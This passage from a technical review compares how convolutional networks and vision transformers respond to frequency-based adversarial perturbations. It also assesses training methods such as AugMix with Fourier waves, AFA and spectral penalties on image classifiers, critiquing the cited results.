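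I find the result for the hybrid network more convincing. The hybrid has the same transformer size and pretraining data as ViT-B/16, but takes its patches from the features of a ResNet-50 instead of pixels. Accuracy fell from 53.1% to 29.2% on the high band and rose from 64.3% to 81.4% on the low band. Convolutional layers at the front were thus enough to make a transformer's results look like those of a convolutional network.

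T2T-ViT, which merges neighbouring patches step by step before the main attention layers, behaved similarly, but unlike the plain transformers in the table, it was not pretrained on a larger data set. T2T-ViT-24 did better than T2T-ViT-14, which Shao and colleagues attributed to the larger model's higher proportion of transformer blocks. T2T-ViT-24 also has about three times as many weights, so size is another possible explanation.

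Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, filtered the whole adversarial image instead of the perturbation. They attacked networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, then let through more and more of the spectrum, starting from the lowest frequencies. At low frequencies, convolutional networks classified the filtered adversarial images about as well as the filtered natural ones. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy on the adversarial images peaked at around 40%, then fell to zero as the filter let in higher frequencies. Transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on adversarial images than on natural ones at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues concluded that adversarial images fool convolutional networks through middle and high frequencies, and transformers through low and middle ones.

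Resolution could produce much of this difference. The paper does not give the input size, but the researchers may have enlarged the images, since one of the transformers, ViT-B/16, would divide a 32×32 image into only four patches. If they did, the comparison has the same problem as one between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet heat maps, because the same number of cycles per image is a high frequency for one network and a low one for the other.

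### Changing phases and magnitudes

Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, suspected that attacks on pixels favour transformers because they mostly add fine patterns. They built an attack that can instead shift the phase of each Fourier coefficient or multiply its magnitude. It minimises

λ · (ℓ2 distance from the original image) − (classification loss)

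where a larger λ keeps the attacked image closer to the original. Like other phase attacks, this one favours the strong low frequencies of natural images.

The pixel attack was the most effective one against ResNet50 and ResNet152, while the phase attack was the most effective one against two ViTs and Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows. Where success rates were fairly high, the transformers were more fragile than the ResNets to phase and magnitude changes, but no more fragile to pixel changes. Phase attacks on ResNet50 distorted mainly high frequencies, while those on the transformers distorted mainly low ones. When Kim and colleagues restricted phase changes to the highest frequency band, the attack became stronger against ResNet50 but much weaker against ViT-B.

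These results don't seem to depend on pretraining, since Kim and colleagues saw similar trends when all the networks had been pretrained on the same ImageNet-1k data. But the transformer DeiT-S was most fragile to phase changes when trained without imitating a convolutional network, and most fragile to pixel changes, as the ResNets were, when it learned partly by imitating one.

The trend also disappeared for very small perturbations. Above a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 45 to 50 decibels (a root-mean-square change below about 0.8 to 1.4 grey levels), the ViTs were about as robust as the ResNets to phase and magnitude changes. In this range, the ResNets were more fragile to pixel changes than all the transformers.

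The pixel attack can produce any image that the phase attack can, and Kim and colleagues compared the two at equal image distortion. The pixel attack therefore did worse on transformers partly because its search missed stronger perturbations, as happened with the unrestricted attacks that did worse than low-frequency ones. Kim and colleagues' explanation fits this. As they scaled up a pixel perturbation, the features of ViT-B and Swin-B changed direction sharply, which makes the gradient a poor guide to the effect of larger perturbations. The features followed a much straighter path under the phase attack.

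In another test, Kim and colleagues combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these hybrids to the class of the image that supplied the phases, compared with 2.0% for ResNet50. This supports the idea that transformers rely more on phase, although it doesn't show at which frequencies.

### Are transformers more robust overall?

Many transformers are more robust than ordinary convolutional networks to very small perturbations. Shao and colleagues found that ViT-B/16 kept 39.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and the ResNet50 kept 13.2% when each pixel could change by at most 0.001, or about a quarter of a grey level. At a limit of 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels, every network they tested had less than 1% accuracy.

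Attention alone does not guarantee this advantage. Swin-S, a smaller relative of Swin-B, kept only 7.9% at the smaller limit, less than the ResNet50. It had seemed more robust than the ResNet50 under PGD, at 40.0% against 28.2%, so the 40-step attack used in the frequency experiment was too weak to rank some of these networks correctly. Shao and colleagues argued that weak optimisation did not explain the transformers' advantage, because the loss levelled off as they added PGD steps. But the loss can level off even when the attack has not found the worst perturbation, as the comparison of pixel and phase attacks suggests.

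Differences in training account for some of the variation:

- ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L had pretraining on 14 million images, and the ResNet50 had none. However, another ResNet50 with pretraining on 940 million images kept only 8.1% under AutoAttack, so more data did not make that architecture more robust.
- DeiT-S/16 is the closest match to the ResNet50 in size (22 against 25 million weights), training images and clean accuracy (77.7% against 77.6%). It kept 30.2% under AutoAttack, more than twice as much. The DeiT method uses extra data augmentation, which might explain the gap.
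- A ViT-B/16 trained from scratch, without large-scale pretraining or strong augmentation, kept 59.8%. Its training used sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss rises little when they change slightly, and this may have improved its robustness.

Shao and colleagues' frequency results include none of these better-matched networks, so the matching supports their claim about overall robustness more than their claim about frequencies. The overall advantage was also small on CIFAR-10, where a fine-tuned transformer kept 62.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD at a perturbation limit of 0.003, and a WideResNet kept 59.2%.

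Kim and colleagues' review describes a similar disagreement. Some studies found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, while others found no difference. Bai and colleagues (2021) trained both architectures with a common setup and found similar robustness.

The comparison by Huang and colleagues has better controls. They took a ConvNeXt-B and a ViT-B/16, both pretrained without labels using DINOv3, and trained them adversarially on 224×224 ImageNet images with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack. For the second row, they added images generated by a diffusion model to the training set. For the third, they also trained the classifier's features to match those of a diffusion model.

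| Training | ConvNeXt-B, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ViT-B/16, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B, ℓ2 2.0 | ViT-B/16, ℓ2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 49.4 | 51.6 | 40.0 | 53.3 |
| With generated images | 54.3 | 54.9 | 43.5 | 50.8 |
| With matched features too | 56.4 | 55.5 | 47.6 | 55.8 |

The two architectures were within about two points of each other against the ℓ∞ attack used in training, with the convolutional network slightly ahead in the last row. Against ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training, the transformer led by 7 to 13 points. An ℓ2 limit lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or a few frequencies. These results do not show which the attacker did, so the ℓ2 gap could be unrelated to frequency.

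### Single waves and Fourier norms

Paul and Chen used the method of Yin and colleagues to draw heat maps from 1,000 ImageNet images, and listed percentiles of the error rate over all frequencies.

| Percentile of error rate | ResNet-50 | BiT-m r101x3 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 21.8% | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| 50th | 40.4% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| 95th | 63.6% | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The transformer had the lowest error throughout, with a median 33 points below the ResNet-50's. But BiT, a convolutional network like the ResNet-50, had a median 24 points below the ResNet-50's. BiT is much larger than the ResNet-50 and, like the transformer, was pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection. Size and pretraining may therefore matter more here than attention.

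The transformer's figures are also suspiciously low. ViT-L/16 misclassifies about 15% of ordinary ImageNet images, yet its median error with a wave added is 7.6%. Adding a wave should not halve the error rate, so the heat map probably uses a different error measure or different images. Until that is clear, the gap between BiT and the transformer is weak evidence.

Paul and Chen's tests on corrupted images give mixed support for the idea that vision transformers are weak at low frequencies. Two of the corruptions, contrast and fog, are low-frequency. At the highest severity, the transformers did better than comparable BiT networks on fog and every other corruption except contrast.

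None of the comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks described here limits an attack's Fourier-ℓ∞ norm, and only Paul and Chen's uses single waves. The heat maps for DINOv2, a vision transformer, compared training methods, not architectures. Huang and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 would be a good pair for both tests because they share their pretraining method, input resolution and adversarial training. Versions without adversarial training would also be needed, since it shifts sensitivity towards low frequencies and could hide a difference between the architectures.

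## Does training on Fourier noise remove the fragility?

Training on images with added waves removes most of a network's fragility to single waves, at least up to the strengths used in training. It also improves accuracy on images with natural damage such as noise or blur. We don't know whether it helps against worst-case attacks, because the two main studies of it did not report accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack. When other researchers changed which frequencies a network relies on, robustness to such attacks improved little or got worse.

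### Adding waves to AugMix

AugMix is a data augmentation method that sends each training image through three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image or reducing the number of grey levels. It averages the three results with random weights and blends the average with the original image. Soklaski and colleagues included another operation, which adds a Fourier wave with a random frequency, orientation, phase and strength. They drew the frequency uniformly because choosing uniformly among all possible waves would favour high frequencies.

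They trained WideResNets with the same architecture and loss, with and without the new operation, and then added each possible wave separately to the CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives the average error rate over all waves in per cent, with the worst wave's error in brackets. The lengths are per colour channel and correspond to amplitudes of about 11, 23 and 45 grey levels.

| Wave length | Ordinary training | AugMix | AugMix with waves |
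|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 (83) | 12 (38) | 6 (8) |
| 2 | 46 (88) | 28 (83) | 9 (15) |
| 4 | 68 (90) | 53 (90) | 19 (44) |

For waves of length 2, plain AugMix had lower error than ordinary training only at some middle and high frequencies. Adding waves to training lowered error across the whole heat map. The resulting network had 5.2% error on clean images, and the worst wave of length 2 added only about ten percentage points. The worst wave of length 4 still caused 44% error, probably because training had included no waves longer than 2.

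The test used a phase absent from training. This is a mild form of generalisation, since a wave of any phase is a weighted sum of two other waves at the same frequency.

The worst wave in each row is a universal perturbation. Soklaski and colleagues left for future work a test against the stronger, optimised universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They expected their network to have some protection against these, because the patterns exploit narrow bands of high frequencies to which the network had become much less sensitive.

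The effect on common corruptions was smaller. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, the error was 27.0% with ordinary training, 10.9% with AugMix and 9.9% with AugMix and waves.

Resistance to waves did not always carry over to corruptions with similar frequencies. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) classes three of the 15 corruptions as high-frequency: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values. On the CIFAR-100 version at the highest strength, adding waves to AugMix clearly improved accuracy on several noise and digital corruptions but reduced it on impulse noise and on contrast changes, which are low-frequency. The average spectrum of a corruption does not fully predict which training will help, as was also the case with the fog-like noise that Yin and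 colleagues tried.

### Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation

Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, kept the waves apart from the other augmentations. Their method, Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA), makes two copies of each training image. One copy gets ordinary visual augmentation, such as AugMix. The other gets waves, in four steps:

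1. For each colour channel c, draw a frequency f between 1 and the image width, and a direction ω between 0 and π.
2. Build the wave A with that frequency and direction, scaled to length 1.
3. Draw a strength σ from an exponential distribution, so that most waves are weak and a few are very strong.
4. Add σA to the channel and clip the result to the range from black to white.

The red, green and blue channels therefore usually contain different stripes. Robustness improved most at average strengths of 10 to 15, which are amplitudes of about 16 to 24 grey levels on a 224×224 image.

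Vaish and colleagues treat the image as an infinite plane when they prove that each wave changes a single frequency. On a finite image, a wave at a random angle rarely completes a whole number of cycles along both axes, so it spreads over several neighbouring Fourier coefficients.

The network classifies both copies, and the loss is the average of the two classification losses:

loss = ½ · [ loss(visually augmented copy) + loss(copy with waves) ]

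Strong waves change the averages and variances that batch normalisation uses to rescale each channel. AFA therefore keeps two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for each copy, and uses only the visual set at test time. Any robustness to waves must then come from the weights that the two copies share.

The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with AFA. The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and the similar ImageNet-C. PRIME and TrivialAugment are other methods that apply random visual transformations.

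| Network and data | Visual augmentation | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.2 → 94.7 | 73.7 → 88.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Standard | 78.3 → 77.9 | 48.3 → 62.5 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Standard | 68.9 → 68.2 | 32.9 → 35.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Standard | 75.6 → 76.5 | 39.2 → 46.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | AugMix | 74.7 → 75.6 | 43.4 → 50.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | PRIME | 72.1 → 74.5 | 49.2 → 53.9 |
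| ResNet-50, ImageNet | TrivialAugment | 75.9 → 76.6 | 43.4 → 50.3 |

In these tests, clean accuracy often rose, and where it fell, it fell by less than one percentage point. The separate copies help preserve it. When Vaish and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18 only on images with added waves, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.3% to 72.3%.

AFA's gains may look larger than they are for two reasons. First, AFA takes about twice the computation of standard training because every image passes through the network twice. A control with two visually augmented copies of each image would show how much the second pass contributes. Second, one of the other corruption benchmarks contains single-frequency stripes and concentric sine waves, which closely resemble the training waves. The ImageNet ResNet-18 gained 6.9 points on that benchmark, compared with 3.0 on ImageNet-C.

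Heat maps for the ImageNet ResNet-18 show errors at low and middle-to-high frequencies after training with PRIME or TrivialAugment. Adding AFA reduced these errors, especially at middle to high frequencies. Vaish and colleagues do not report the error under the worst wave. They describe multiplying each wave by a random number between −1 and 1, whereas Yin and colleagues used +1 or −1. The average wave would then have only half the stated length, so the two studies' error rates are not directly comparable.

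Vaish and colleagues call their images with waves "adversarial", but AFA draws the waves at random rather than searching for the most damaging ones. They altered three images in many ways and plotted the network's hidden features. In the plot, images with waves looked more like PGD examples than like visually augmented ones. This may explain why the waves are useful in training, but it does not show that the trained network resists PGD, and Vaish and colleagues did not report its accuracy under PGD. Chen and colleagues recommend paying more attention to low and middle frequencies when improving adversarially trained networks, whereas AFA's clearest gains were at middle to high ones.

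### Penalties on the spectrum

Krishnamachari and colleagues changed the loss instead of the images. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, they added a penalty on the share of gradient power P_k in each ring of frequencies. The low-frequency version, for images N pixels wide, is

loss + λ · Σ P_k, summed over rings k > N/6

The middle-frequency and high-frequency versions each penalise power outside their own band. A fourth version rewards a network for spreading its power evenly over the rings. Outer rings contain more waves, so the network is still more sensitive to a typical broad wave than to a typical fine one.

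Training with the middle-frequency penalty gives much higher accuracy on ordinary images than filtering the training images does. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the penalty reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 33.8% for one trained on images with only their middle frequencies.

The next table gives a ResNet-50's percentage accuracy on clean images, then its average over all waves of length 4.

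| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, waves | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 31.5 | 76.2 | 14.9 |
| Favouring low frequencies | 87.1 | 47.5 | 62.5 | 30.0 |
| Favouring middle frequencies | 90.6 | 54.3 | 70.7 | 37.3 |
| Spreading over all rings | 87.9 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 14.6 |

These gains were smaller than those from training on waves, and achieving them reduced clean accuracy more. Under waves of length 4, the ordinary WideResNet that Soklaski and colleagues tested had an average accuracy of 32%, almost the same as this ordinary ResNet-50. AugMix with waves raised the WideResNet's accuracy to 81%, while the best penalty raised the ResNet-50's to 54.3%.

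The penalties had varied effects on corrupted images from 25 ImageNet classes. Spreading power over all rings raised accuracy on foggy images from 44.6% to 59.7% and on clean images from 84.6% to 88.5%. A stronger low-frequency penalty gave the highest accuracy on out-of-focus images, 71.5% compared with 59.2% for ordinary training. The results table covers blur, weather and digital corruptions but not noise.

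The paper does not report accuracy under attack, and the penalty gives little reason to expect robustness to attacks. The penalty depends only on how the gradient's power is divided among frequencies, so doubling the whole gradient would make the network more sensitive to every small perturbation but leave the penalty unchanged.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, did test their method against attacks. They started with adversarial training and added a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs f on a clean image and on its attacked version:

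λ · ‖F(f(x)) − F(f(x + δ))‖₁

This method is called spectral alignment regularisation. In a second version, the clean image is processed by a copy of the network whose weights are an average of those from earlier in training, which protects accuracy on clean images. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy in per cent. The attacks change each pixel by at most 8/255.

| Data and training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
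|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 82.0 | 51.7 | 48.2 |
| With penalty and averaging | 81.7 | 55.1 | 50.2 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 54.2 | 27.8 | 23.8 |
| With penalty and averaging | 53.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial | 46.6 | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| With penalty and averaging | 46.6 | 25.6 | 19.6 |

The gains under AutoAttack are credible but small, and roughly half to two thirds as large as those under PGD.

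They also provide little evidence about image frequencies, because the penalty takes the Fourier transform of the network's outputs, which for a classifier are a list of class scores. Renumbering the classes would change the penalty without changing the images. With a Euclidean distance, the transform would change the penalty only by a constant factor. The ablation studies vary the distance and the strength of the penalty but do not remove the transform, so a simple penalty on differences between class scores might work as well.

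### Why resisting waves is not enough

The methods improve different kinds of robustness:

| Method | Single waves | Common corruptions | Worst-case attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix with waves | Large gain, even for the worst wave | Small gain over AugMix | Not reported |
| AFA | Better heat maps, no worst-wave figure | Gain in nearly every test | Not reported |
| Penalty on gradient spectrum | Moderate gain on CIFAR-10, mixed elsewhere | Depends on the penalty and corruption | Not reported |
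| Penalty on output spectrum | Not reported | Not reported | Small gain under AutoAttack |

Soklaski and colleagues searched for the worst wave by trying every frequency, without using gradients, so gradient masking could not have hidden a weakness. But they searched for a single wave to use on all the images. An attacker who chose the frequency and phase separately for each image would do at least as well, and perhaps much better.

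Combining waves, as in the earlier heat-map example, could do much more damage than using a single wave. If a linear predictor is equally sensitive to all 1,024 waves of a 32×32 channel, the best combination changes its score 32 times as much as a single wave of the same length. Resisting every wave of length 2 would therefore guarantee resistance only to combinations of length 2/32, or about 0.06. The usual PGD limit of 8/255 per pixel allows a length of about 1.0, 16 times as much. A deep network could do better or worse, so only an attack such as AutoAttack could show how robust it is.

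### Does changing frequency reliance change robustness?

Adversarially trained networks rely mainly on low frequencies. Huang and colleagues tested whether this reliance makes a network robust by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. The network classified 92.0% of ordinary test images correctly but only 0.05% under PGD attack. The adversarially trained network classified 51.7% correctly under the same attack.

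Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started from networks whose last hidden layer had been trained, in earlier work, to match activity in the human visual system, measured by brain scans of people looking at pictures. Networks trained to match later stages of visual processing were more robust to PGD, and the researchers tested whether a change in frequency reliance was the reason.

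They measured reliance by attacking each network with PGD and calculating how the power of the successful perturbations was distributed over frequencies. They then compared a baseline network with ten others, seven guided by different brain regions and three controls. The table gives the rank correlation between the change in a band's share of power and the gain in robustness.

| Cycles per image | Correlation with robustness |
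|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

Earlier experiments had identified the band from 28 to 56 cycles, the "human channel", as the one people need to recognise objects. Networks' reliance on this band has a correlation of 0.98 with their robustness, which suggests that relying on it makes them robust. But the same brain data could have changed both the frequencies the networks rely on and their robustness.

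To separate the two, Shao and colleagues trained new ResNet-18s on 50 ImageNet classes without any brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they randomised the phases outside a chosen frequency band. This keeps the strength of every frequency but destroys the shape information outside the band, so the network has to get it from inside the band. They trained five networks for each condition and tested them with PGD on unaltered images, with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 7/255.

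The frequency profiles moved towards the chosen bands, but robustness did not follow the correlations:

- Favouring the human channel made the networks less robust, and a stronger bias made them worse.
- Favouring low frequencies had little effect or helped slightly.
- Favouring both bands also made the networks less robust than the baseline.

Training networks to favour low frequencies changed their frequency profiles much more than brain guidance had, but improved their robustness less. Scrambling only the human channel reduced robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles instead reduced it further. The researchers concluded that changed frequency reliance is probably a by-product of learning more brain-like representations, not the main cause of robustness.

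The low-frequency result is more convincing than the human-channel result. The formula printed for the human-channel filter peaks at 2^4.5, or about 23 cycles, and falls to half strength at 16 and 32 cycles. Most of that range lies below the 28 to 56 cycles where the correlation was 0.98. If the formula is correct, the experiment mostly favoured the wrong frequencies, but it may be a misprint, since the researchers report that reliance did rise in the intended band.

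The robustness score also measures accuracy under attack without adjusting for clean accuracy, so a network that learned less from scrambled images would tend to score lower. Because PGD was the only attack used to score robustness, the small gains from low frequencies still need to be checked with AutoAttack.

Shao and colleagues note that changing the training images might not reproduce a preference built into the visual system. They cite earlier work in which a fixed blurring layer at the front of a network improved robustness. But such a layer also changes the gradients an attack follows, so the improvement may partly reflect a weaker attack.

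### What a flat heat map implies

The comparison between the two AugMix networks shows that training data can greatly reduce a network's sensitivity to particular waves. The architecture and loss were the same, but adding waves to the training images cut the error under the worst wave of length 2 from 83% to 15%. Any preference the architecture has for certain frequencies is therefore a default that training can change. This is consistent with the result that a linear convolutional layer always amplifies some wave at least as much as any other pattern, because later layers can learn to ignore the layer's response to that wave.

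It also does not contradict the theorem about gradient descent, because the theorem takes the training data as given, and that data includes images with waves. In the earlier example, the only training image has four pixels, x = (3, 1, 1, 1), and its spectrum is also (3, 1, 1, 1). The linear theory predicts that the two-layer convolutional network puts all its weight on the constant coefficient.

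Now suppose we also train on every copy of x made by adding a single wave of Fourier-ℓ1 size 4, counting the constant as a wave. One copy has a constant coefficient of 3 − 4 = −1, so the old predictor misclassifies it. Among the predictors that classify every copy correctly, the one with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm gives all four frequencies equal weight, which means its output depends only on the first pixel.

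| | Trained on x alone | Trained with waves |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the predictor's spectrum | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Fourier-ℓ1 size tolerated on x | 3 | 6 |
| Fourier-ℓ∞ size tolerated on x | 3 | 1.5 |

Training with waves doubles the tolerance to single-frequency attacks but halves the tolerance to attacks spread over all frequencies. Subtracting 3 from the first pixel, which changes every coefficient by 1.5, now brings the score to zero. In this example, the model with the flat heat map is more vulnerable to the attack that a linear convolutional network should resist best.

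Deep networks may not make the same trade. Soklaski and colleagues' two AugMix networks would be good networks to test for this, using a Fourier-ℓ∞ attack and a search for the most damaging single wave on each image. If the network trained with waves did better than the other on both tests, its training would have done more than move the fragility from single waves to combinations of them.
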